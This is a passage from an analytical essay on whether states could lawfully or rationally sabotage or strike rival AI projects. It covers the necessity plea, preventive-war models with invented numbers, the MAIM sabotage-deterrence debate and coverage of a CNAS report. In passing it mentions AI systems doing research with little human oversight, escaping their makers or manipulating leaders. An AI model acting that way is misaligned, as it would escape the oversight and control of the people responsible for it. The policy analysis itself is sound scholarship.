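Under the "only way" condition, A must use any lawful alternative that would work, even if it is slower or more expensive. The Commission includes cooperation with other states and through international organisations among these alternatives. A would have to explain why it could not cut off B's supply of chips, publish its evidence or go to the Security Council. If B were weeks from an irreversible step, A might have a convincing explanation. The operation must also do some good. If B resumes the run after a week's delay, the operation has safeguarded nothing unless A used the week to persuade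 B or to prepare.

B's own interests are less of an obstacle. Losing a week of research does not seriously impair an essential interest, and B's people are in as much danger as A's. Permanently destroying the programme would be harder to excuse, because B could point to the patients the research might save.

A's own conduct may defeat the plea. If A has raced B to build the same technology, sold B the chips or turned down an offer of a mutual halt, B can argue that A contributed to the danger. The contribution has to be substantial, so exporting a few components would not defeat the plea. But the United States and China would each have trouble showing that the other had created the risk alone. A smaller country with no frontier AI of its own would be less open to this objection, but it would probably be less able to carry out the operation.

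A state could therefore conceivably plead necessity for a short, reversible interruption of another state's AI development if it had strong evidence, but the plea is unlikely to succeed on the evidence governments usually have.

### Why necessity does not excuse an armed strike

A 1967 precedent seems at first to favour a bolder operation. The Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled oil. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain stressed the extreme danger but gave no legal justification, and no state protested. States later concluded a treaty on intervening at sea against oil pollution.

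A could say that it too would be destroying a dangerous object to prevent a disaster. But A would be bombing a working installation on another state's soil, probably with people inside and against the government's will, whereas Britain bombed a stranded ship on the high seas.

A state cannot plead necessity for an attack of that kind, because under Article 26 no excuse in the Articles covers a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory. An air strike on a data centre in another state fits that definition unless it is lawful as self-defence or authorised by the Security Council.

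A minority of lawyers think necessity could still excuse lesser force. The Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the prohibition of aggression, but not of every use of force. In 1980 Roberto Ago suggested that a limited incursion, for example to remove a source of danger just across a border, might fall short of aggression, so necessity could still excuse it. On this view, necessity might excuse A's agents for cutting the power cable to B's data centre if they hurt nobody and every other condition of the plea was met.

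The Commission left the point open in 1980, but its 2001 commentary says that Article 25 is not intended for conduct that the rules on force already regulate. Those rules have their own exceptions, and if necessity were also available, a state that failed to prove an armed attack could try to justify the same operation on that ground. The Corfu Channel judgment supports the same conclusion. After the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had broken the law first. The minority view is arguable for very slight force, but a government would be unwise to rely on it.

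### Retorsion and chip export controls

A state needs none of these excuses for retorsion, because retorsion breaks no duty. As Stroppa notes, it is always available to an injured state, and an uninjured state may use it too. A can expel B's diplomats, end scientific exchanges or refuse to sell B advanced chips. It need not give notice or prove that B has acted unlawfully or that a disaster is near. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

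Whether an embargo is retorsion depends on what A has promised. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ did not regard the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but held it unlawful because it breached the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. WTO rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for essential security interests, and the United States maintains that each member decides for itself what those interests require. If that defence failed, the controls would breach WTO law and the United States would need an excuse for them.

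Export controls act slowly and do not affect chips that B already has or can make itself, so they may come too late for a government that fears an imminent training run. But a court would ask what lawful means A had already tried. If A was still selling chips to B when A sabotaged the run, it could hardly claim that sabotage was the only way to protect itself.

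## Why a feared shift in power can lead to preventive war

A government that finds no lawful ground for attacking a rival's AI project may attack it anyway. States have sometimes started wars because fighting now looked better than facing a stronger rival later, which political scientists call preventive war. The theory of preventive war describes when a government has a reason to strike, but having a reason does not give it a right to do so.

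### Why a bargain can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why governments go to war at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates such a bargain with two imaginary countries. Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If Weakville hands over 80 per cent of what Strongland could expect to seize by winning, both avoid the costs of war.

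Fearon gave two main reasons why such a bargain may fail. The first is private information, since each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and will to fight and has an incentive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. No world government enforces deals between states, so a state that becomes stronger can demand new terms.

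A rising state, B, finds it hard to reassure a declining state, A. B may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but A knows that B's next government, or the same one after a change of mind, could break the promise and win the war that followed. A may therefore attack even if B has no aggressive plans and both sides know exactly how strong the other is. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism. War follows when power will shift so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate the declining one in time.

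Superintelligence could make the problem unusually severe. Writers on AI use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead so great that no other state or group of states could resist the state that holds it. Nobody could then punish that state for breaking an earlier treaty. The LessWrong essay gives a country that alone develops superintelligence a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. That figure is the author's guess, but the argument holds if A's leaders believe something similar.

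### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each year B offers A a share, and A either accepts it or goes to war. The winner takes the whole prize that year and every year after, but fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a year from then on. Both governments value a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9). An income of 1 a year for ever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

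A would win a war now with probability 0.6, so the war is worth

(0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

If the balance of power never changed, A would accept half the prize every year, which is also worth 5. B would agree, because its chance of winning a war is 0.4 and fighting would bring it only 0.3 a year.

Suppose that B's AI will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1 next year, and A knows it. From then on, a war would be worth (0.1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 0 to A, so B could keep the whole prize without fearing an attack. A cannot hold B to a promise to go on sharing, so the most B can credibly offer is the entire prize this year, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth 5 to A, so A fights. The war leaves the two countries with 8 between them, though they could have shared 10.

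If A's chance of winning will fall only to 0.55, A will still have a credible threat of war next year, worth 4.5, and B will have to keep offering it part of the prize. B's best offer is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to A, and peace narrowly holds. Much greater losses from war also preserve peace. If A's losses from fighting are 0.55 a year, as they might be between nuclear powers, war is worth only 0.5 to A, so A does better to accept the whole prize for one year, even if it will get nothing afterwards.

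| Expected change | A's chance of winning next year | Yearly cost of war | Value of war now to A | B's best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | War |
| Small shift | 0.55 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| Large shift, ruinous war | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

With the lower cost of war, A is indifferent between fighting now and waiting if its chance of winning will fall to about 0.544, so an expected loss of less than six percentage points in one year is enough to start a war. The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If A's chance dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten equal yearly steps, B could avoid war by giving A 95 per cent of the prize in the first year and a little less each year after that. A would end up just as weak, but B would have compensated it along the way. Powell's argument is therefore much more worrying if AI transforms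 military power in a year than if armies take twenty years to absorb it.

The illustration assumes that war settles the matter permanently, whereas the raids on Iraq and Iran gained only an uncertain amount of time. A raid that only delays B is worth less to A than a victory, and A may have to repeat it. But a raid may also harm A much less than a war would, so a government could find it attractive even though the benefit was temporary.

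B could also avoid war by making its promise believable. In the example, A would accept any guaranteed share above half. The LessWrong essay suggests two ways AI might help. Better lie detection could show that leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign, though it could not bind their successors. Developers could also build a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would reassure A only if A could verify that B was running the model it had shown to inspectors and that B could not retrain it later.

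This reasoning fits the rival case best. In the reckless case, evidence of the danger could work better than guarantees, because B does not want a disaster either. A commitment problem reappears in the private-developer case, because B's government may sincerely promise a halt and then fail to impose it on the company.

### When A cannot see what B is doing

A has so far known exactly how far its power would fall. Suppose instead that B's project has a probability *q* of cutting A's chance of winning to 0.1, and that A's chance otherwise stays at 0.6 for good. B's best credible offer is now worth

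1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5.5 − 4.5*q*.

A prefers war if *q* is above about 11 per cent. In the earlier example, A's analysts put it at 30 per cent for B's January training run. The offer is then worth 4.15, so A fights. In seven out of ten such wars, B's project would have failed anyway. Schmitt's reading of self-defence requires an attack to be almost certain, so a government could have a strong motive for war long before it had a legal case.

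The target also responds to the danger of attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observe in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in military power result from a decision to arm. If A could see that decision perfectly, its threat of preventive war would deter B, and no war would happen. But if A knows that B might hope to finish arming in secret, A may attack on ambiguous evidence, so it sometimes attacks a country that was not arming at all. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against innocent targets.

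*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models how the incentive for preventive war changes over time. In the model, one state works on a nuclear weapon while another follows its efforts and progress through imperfect intelligence. The observer has little reason to fight while success seems remote, since the programme may fail by itself. War becomes more attractive as the observer comes to believe the weapon is close. An intelligence error can therefore lead the observer to start a needless war or to let the programme finish unopposed.

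AI projects are harder to follow than most nuclear programmes, especially when companies keep their best models for internal use. Espionage may reduce the uncertainty. IAPS expects China to monitor American AI development closely and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent this. It also notes that many influential people in China seem sceptical that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If so, China's government might know a great deal about an American project and still not fear it.

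More information does not always make war less likely. In the example, inspections would cause a war if they led A to raise its estimate of *q* from 5 per cent to 30. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the contributors disagree about whether the race should be fast or slow. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies that haste already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument about private information is good, but a fast race makes the commitment problem worse because the declining state has less time to negotiate compensation.

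### How likely is an attack over AI?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research institute, have applied the theory directly to AGI. They published *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as a working paper in May 2025, and RAND issued a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash leave aside whether AGI is technically near and ask what governments would do if progress towards it continued.

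They identify four variables, in a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*:

1. the nature of the expected shift in power
2. how well different preventive strategies would work
3. what those strategies would cost
4. how far leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable, including the danger that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

The illustration above varies the shift in power and the cost of war. It assumes that a war settles everything and that B will fully exploit its strength, but either assumption can be wrong. If A's bombs could not reach B's hidden copies of the model, A would gain less by attacking. If A were confident that B would go on sharing fairly, A would have little to fear. Such confidence explains why the United States would hardly consider bombing a British data centre, whatever Britain was training there.

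Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders would also have to believe that a strike could work without setting off a general war. They might attack only if they held all these beliefs and thought their enemies were bent on destroying them.

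Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also judge that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual assumption that the country that is behind would bomb or sabotage the leader.

Their variables suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than one that is behind. The monopolist has seen what the technology can do, so it doesn't have to rely on forecasts. It may also expect its new military advantages to let it attack more effectively and with fewer losses. A state that is behind would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence, and against an opponent it may not be able to defeat. But history gives some reason for caution about this argument. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some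 Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb, but President Truman did not order one.

A monopolist would also have the weaker legal case, because it would be attacking another state for acquiring something that it already possessed itself.

The finding of a low probability applies to war, whereas the comparison in the revised version concerns "preventive attacks", a wider term that could include an operation too limited to start a war. The estimate is also a judgement drawn from theory and scenarios, since no government has yet had an AGI monopoly to defend. It still counts against treating war as the natural result of a race.

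Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the study that he and others may make governments more willing to attack by persuading them that AGI will transform the world. Keeping leaders ignorant would also be risky, because they might then learn the truth suddenly during a crisis. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND instead propose making American AI infrastructure more resilient, which would reduce what an attack could achieve.

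### Whether AGI would end nuclear deterrence

The nuclear case in the illustration depends on A believing that B could still inflict ruinous damage. Some analysts fear that AI could let a state prevent such damage by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon rejects this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even a country with AGI would find it extremely hard to escape mutual vulnerability to the destruction of cities, which he sees as the core of the nuclear age.

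He describes how states could counter several threats from AGI. If AGI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, that country could physically disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI could build a perfect missile shield, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Some limits would apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chose an attack route by tossing coins in private, even an enemy with AGI could not predict the route before the order went out.

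A disarming first strike must work almost perfectly on the first attempt, against an opponent trying to stop it, without any rehearsal under real conditions. Fearon concludes that AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power or take large parts of its territory, so getting AGI first does not justify panic or a military attack. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust within societies.

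Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. More generally, he objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because so strong a premise makes ordinary strategic analysis impossible. If AGI had such power, no defence would work, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Someone like Yudkowsky might accept much of that conclusion and use it to argue for a worldwide ban.

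His argument also does not help much in the reckless case. He says he has no considered view on the danger of artificial systems with their own agency, and nuclear retaliation does not obviously deter a system that has escaped from its makers.

Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government may attack first if it thinks its rival will soon be capable of one. Brundage similarly warns of a perceived "imperative to strike first". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and argues that a government might run the same risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate.

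Mueller is right that false beliefs can start wars, but even if A fears losing its deterrent later, attacking now risks retaliation because B already has nuclear weapons. In the illustration with the large fall in A's power, A fights only if it expects its losses from war to be less than 0.5 a year. A government facing the risk of nuclear retaliation would put its losses below that threshold only if it thought losing its independence was comparable to destruction, or if it expected B to absorb a limited strike without escalating. The second belief is more plausible and therefore more dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis fits this reading, since President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted.

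### What game theory adds about the race

Preventive-war theory usually takes B's rise as given. Models of an AI race are meant to explain why B does not simply slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between normal development and a faster programme that neglects safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives payoff *A*, while the other receives payoff *B* (these letters do not refer to the two states). If either country rushes, both suffer a shared harm *c*, which represents catastrophes such as loss of control or the misuse of AI to make weapons.

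Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. If only one rushes, the careful country wins with a probability *x* that is below one half. Rushing against a careful rival is therefore worthwhile when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 1.6. If the shared cost is 1, a country that rushes alone can expect 6.6, compared with 6 if both are careful. A country that stays careful while its rival rushes can expect 3.4, compared with 5 if it rushes too. Each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both rush and expect 5, though both could expect 6 if they were careful.

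If the shared cost is 2, rushing alone has a payoff of only 5.6, so two careful countries have no reason to change course. But if one expects the other to rush, it will rush as well. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which both countries want the cautious outcome but each needs assurance that the other will choose it too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and rival states care above all about survival, racing towards it invites a war between great powers.

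Repetition can help states cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other tomorrow for cheating today. AGI weakens that remedy, since the game ends when somebody gets it. Abraham and colleagues therefore also model a race in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the countries earn interim returns while they wait. If each country keeps to one strategy throughout, caution is stable when

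((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is the interim return when both are careful, and *F* is the return to a country that rushes alone. With the earlier figures and a shared cost of 1, the bracket equals 0.6. *C* must then exceed *F* by about 0.07 per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and by 0.6 if the chance is 50 per cent. A deal that is easy to keep while AGI seems distant may therefore collapse as AGI approaches, unless the shared danger outweighs the prize.

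The countries in this model can rush but cannot attack each other, so the model does not measure the risk of war. It also assumes that both governments agree about the rewards and the dangers. A real government that dismissed the risk of catastrophe would act as though *c* were small, even if it were large. The authors acknowledge this, and add that a country might sometimes do better by copying the leader than by being first.

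Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can harm each other's programmes. In his simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage because it leaves each better off regardless of what the other does. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and what he calls "preemptive strikes", and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play has this effect because a country that expects to lose the contest for good has little reason to protect its reputation for later rounds.

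Root also finds that cooperation against the spread of the technology can become worthwhile when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or a system that escapes control. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result by raising *c*. These models cannot show how large the danger is, because their results follow from the payoffs the modellers choose. They do show that for cooperation to last, both governments would have to believe in the shared danger, and each would need some way to check that the other was holding back.

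### How large and how lasting are AI leads?

A lead in AI justifies the fear that preventive-war theorists describe only if it is large enough to change who would win a war and lasts long enough to be used. IAPS argues that the size of the capability gap matters, and that being first by a week matters little. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a different view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, because a few months might separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

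Outsiders can measure such a lead only roughly, by comparing the models that developers have released. Developers in either country may be holding back stronger models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than it appears. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how quickly an army could put a model to use.

Suppose China's best model is three months behind America's. If China's government expects to catch up soon, it has little reason to fight, since in the numerical example a small enough shift does not lead to war. If it expects to stay three months behind indefinitely, it has to consider whether three months of progress could change the outcome of a war.

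Calendar time is becoming a less reliable measure of how far ahead a leader is. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which implies that a three-month lead now covers as much ground as a six-month lead once did. If progress kept accelerating, the leader could pull further ahead in capability even while its rival stayed the same number of months behind. Aschenbrenner's argument would hold in that case. If progress were steady, a three-month lead would be a weak reason for a government to start a war.

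To see what a lead might mean, suppose a company in B is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a mathematical weakness in an encryption method that much of the world uses. The company tells only B's government.

B's intelligence service might then be able to read messages that other governments thought were safe. But this would not by itself win B a war, and the advantage might not last. A developer in A could find the same weakness independently, and A could replace its vulnerable systems once it had identified them.

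Such a lead could also arise without warning. If A heard only that B had found a weakness somewhere, its officials could not tell which methods were affected, how long B had known, or whether B had already used it against them. Even if B's advantage was small, A's armed forces would have to consider that some of their communications might be exposed.

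## Threats of sabotage and the paths to escalation

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can, instead of attacking at once, threaten to sabotage the rival's work if it goes too far, and hope never to do so. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known account of how such threats might keep the peace.

### How mutual sabotage would keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out how the threat of sabotage could deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. According to the paper, a state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Because of the commitment problem, no promise to use that power peacefully would reassure those rivals, so they would sabotage the project rather than let it finish.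 A state that understands this has less reason to begin. The paper singles out the "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research with hardly any human oversight, as the likeliest route to dominance and also a likely way to lose control of the result.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage is realistic because data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that fixing these weaknesses would be slow and would make developers much less competitive.

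States would start by spying on each other's projects. According to MIRI, they would then move from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. This gradual escalation would give the other side several chances to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of where the great powers already stand. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs what states will do with what they should do. A reply posted beneath their article concedes that this could have been clearer. It describes AI projects as things that happen to be vulnerable and that rivals have a motive to sabotage, but it also recommends that states keep them vulnerable, for example by concentrating their chips and not fortifying them. The theory therefore asks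 governments to adopt a policy of threats, though it does not call for immediate attacks on data centres.

The threat of sabotage can deter only if each government can see what the other is building and both know which activities will bring an attack. Sabotage must also be effective enough to make the forbidden project not worth pursuing. Finally, the attacker must stop when the project stops, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by stopping.

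### Red lines and visibility

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a launch that everyone can see. AI has no equivalent, and a state can approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion is a usable line, because most projections say it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague lines can deter too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how severe an attack would trigger one.

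The comparison with cyberattacks is less helpful than its proponents suppose. Everybody knows when a cyberattack has shut down the power grid. But the share of AI research done by machines can rise from 60 to 70 to 80 per cent without any distinct event, and B can call each increase ordinary progress.

MIRI also finds the argument for MAIM circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first, with inspections and checks on the location of chips to follow. That order is reasonable if spies can tell a recursion from a busy commercial laboratory. MIRI doubts that even the developers can judge this, since they often improve a model considerably after its main training has ended.

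MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, where outsiders can see what is happening. People would then give up some benefits of advanced AI, or wait longer for them. An earlier line is also harder to defend in law, because A's claim that an attack is imminent is weaker the further B is from a finished system.

### Whether the threat would deter

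Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different objection in March 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a state loses about as much by halting a programme as by having it sabotaged. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to halt.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a finished project would be worth 10 to B, and sabotage would cost B the 2 it has invested. If sabotage works nine times in ten, B can expect

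0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8

from going ahead. If halting also costs B 2, it goes ahead anyway. But if A halts as well, B has less to fear from stopping, and the cost of halting might be only 0.5. B then prefers to halt. Sabotage has to be reliable even so. If it works eight times in ten, going ahead is worth 0.4, and A must threaten further harm worth more than 0.9 to change B's mind. The break-even point is 87.5 per cent.

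MIRI doubts that sabotage can be so reliable, noting that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy games its analyst had seen, the American and Chinese players usually sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would then have to threaten targets beyond AI. It would be threatening to punish the whole country rather than to make the project fail, which MIRI considers far more dangerous.

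Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. A rival that keeps racing might still choose a less risky method than the recursion, or spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. If it ignores every warning and fortifies its data centres, they say, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

The first part of this reply is fair, since a slower and more careful race is worth something. But it is not fair to infer aggressive intent from fortification. B has good reasons to protect its models from criminals, terrorists and third countries, so a government that treats every new security measure as a sign of aggression will often be mistaken.

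A state might also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation, and the United States might think they were bluffing. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because it works by disrupting the project. But B can still retaliate, so A has to weigh B's response before it acts.

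Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also feared that bad intelligence would lead states to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja share this fear but attribute the danger to the AI race, which they think would tempt states into sabotage even if no one had named the theory. They are right that the temptation already exists. But a government that follows their advice leaves its own projects exposed and prepares to disrupt its rival's, and both choices make an early attack easier. The advice would reduce the overall risk only if talks and inspections lowered the temptation to attack by more than these choices raised it.

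### When a threat is itself unlawful

Suppose state A announces that it will bomb any data centre in state B that runs an intelligence recursion. Under the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the announcement is unlawful if the bombing would be. The Court gave an example close to MAIM when it said that a state may not threaten force to make another "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths", since abandoning a national AI programme is such a path.

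Defenders of MAIM might point to nuclear deterrence, which has lasted for decades and which the Court did not condemn. The Court observed that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible. It said the legality of deterrence under Article 2(4) depends on the force the state envisages, particularly whether that force would necessarily violate necessity and proportionality if meant as defence. It declined to rule on the policy of deterrence as such.

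A threat to respond to an attack can therefore be lawful, because the state may be entitled to do what it threatens. State A, however, is threatening to act before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference when they call MAIM a form of pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Stressing it helps them answer critics who say that MAIM lacks the features of nuclear deterrence, but they lose the best legal argument for deterrence.

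They also argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so that a threat to sabotage it is self-defence. They add that norms will adapt as governments come to understand the stakes. However, Article 51 allows self-defence against an armed attack, and building a system is not an armed attack. The law could change if states generally accepted a new rule, but the states with the largest AI projects have the most to lose from such a rule.

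A threat need not be a formal declaration. In 2000 the crews of Surinamese patrol boats ordered a drilling rig, working in disputed waters under a licence from Guyana, to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences. Nobody fired a shot, but in 2007 an arbitral tribunal held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force. An ultimatum to a private AI company on B's undisputed territory would be even harder to justify. But A does not threaten B just by owning missiles or training hackers. In the Nicaragua case, the Court did not regard American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders as a threat of force in the circumstances.

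Threats to corrupt data or interrupt a run fall outside the ban on threatening force, because the operations themselves usually are not force. Such threats may still break the rule against intervention. The coercion is plain when A tells B exactly what to give up, whereas A could argue that secret sabotage never compelled B to do anything.

B may lawfully warn that it will respond to an armed attack on its data centres with necessary and proportionate force, but it may not strike A merely because A has made an unlawful threat.

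### From a spoiled training run to a war

Suppose A and B both have nuclear weapons, and B's defence ministry is training a large model. A's intelligence service secretly installs code on the training cluster that adds small errors to the calculations. The run fails, and B blames its engineers. A has probably not used force, and it thinks it has easily delayed B by three months. But it has sent B no message. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to show the target that it has crossed a line, which can happen only if the target notices the sabotage and knows who did it.

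In May B finds the code, which resembles software that A has used before. The resemblance is weak evidence against A, because a third state might benefit from a quarrel between A and B, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of losing the project deters B whoever the saboteur is. That is true of B's decision to build, but its decision to retaliate does depend on attribution. If the third state planted the code, B is about to attack a country that has done nothing to it, and A will see the attack as unprovoked.

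B responds in kind by disabling the cooling at one of A's data centres, and several thousand chips overheat. B calls this a countermeasure, but destroying equipment is a use of force, and countermeasures may not include force.

B has also misjudged the building. Besides a commercial AI company, it houses computers that process signals for A's missile-warning system, and for twenty minutes A's officers cannot tell whether missiles are on their way. B meant to punish a laboratory, but to A the attack looks like the start of a nuclear first strike, which would begin by blinding A's defences. This is the most dangerous moment in the sequence. The American review of 2018 listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons.

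A now has a self-defence argument it lacked in February, because B has used force, though perhaps not grave enough to be an armed attack. A destroys B's largest data centre with missiles, killing thirty technicians. Even if B's operation was an armed attack, A's response has to be necessary to stop that attack, and this strike mainly stops the training run A had wanted to stop from the start.

If so, B is the victim of an armed attack, and it can easily show what A struggled to show at every stage, because there are missile fragments, a ruined building and thirty dead. B may use necessary and proportionate force against further strikes, for example by hitting the launchers, and may ask its allies to help. An American tribunal at Nuremberg held that there can be no self-defence against self-defence, so A would have no right to hit back. A would disagree, and both governments would report to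 the Security Council that they were defending themselves. If either had a veto, the Council could do little.

None of these steps follows automatically. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that wars do not start by accident, and that great powers are easiest to deter from a major war because they can foresee the losses. He worries more about small or hidden attacks, which look safe but can escalate. In the example, B could have published its evidence in May and demanded compensation. A could have accepted some embarrassment and admitted the sabotage before B retaliated against the wrong building.

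### The CNAS report and the headlines

This debate reached the newspapers in the late summer of 2026. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS. He assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He doubts that AGI would bring dominance by itself, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. He also finds that China's AI community is not guided by the pursuit of AGI as Silicon Valley is, and may never be.

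One of the summary's nine recommendations is a scenario exercise in which officials would rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary does not mention military strikes.

At an online event a week later, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to physical strikes on data centres. Stokes acknowledged that such strikes could draw the United States and China into a general war.

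Journalists quoted stronger language. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and a passage in which Stokes says that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but the report stipulates AGI as a premise rather than forecasting it. Collins (2026), published a week later as *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes the advice to bomb to Stokes himself in its headline.

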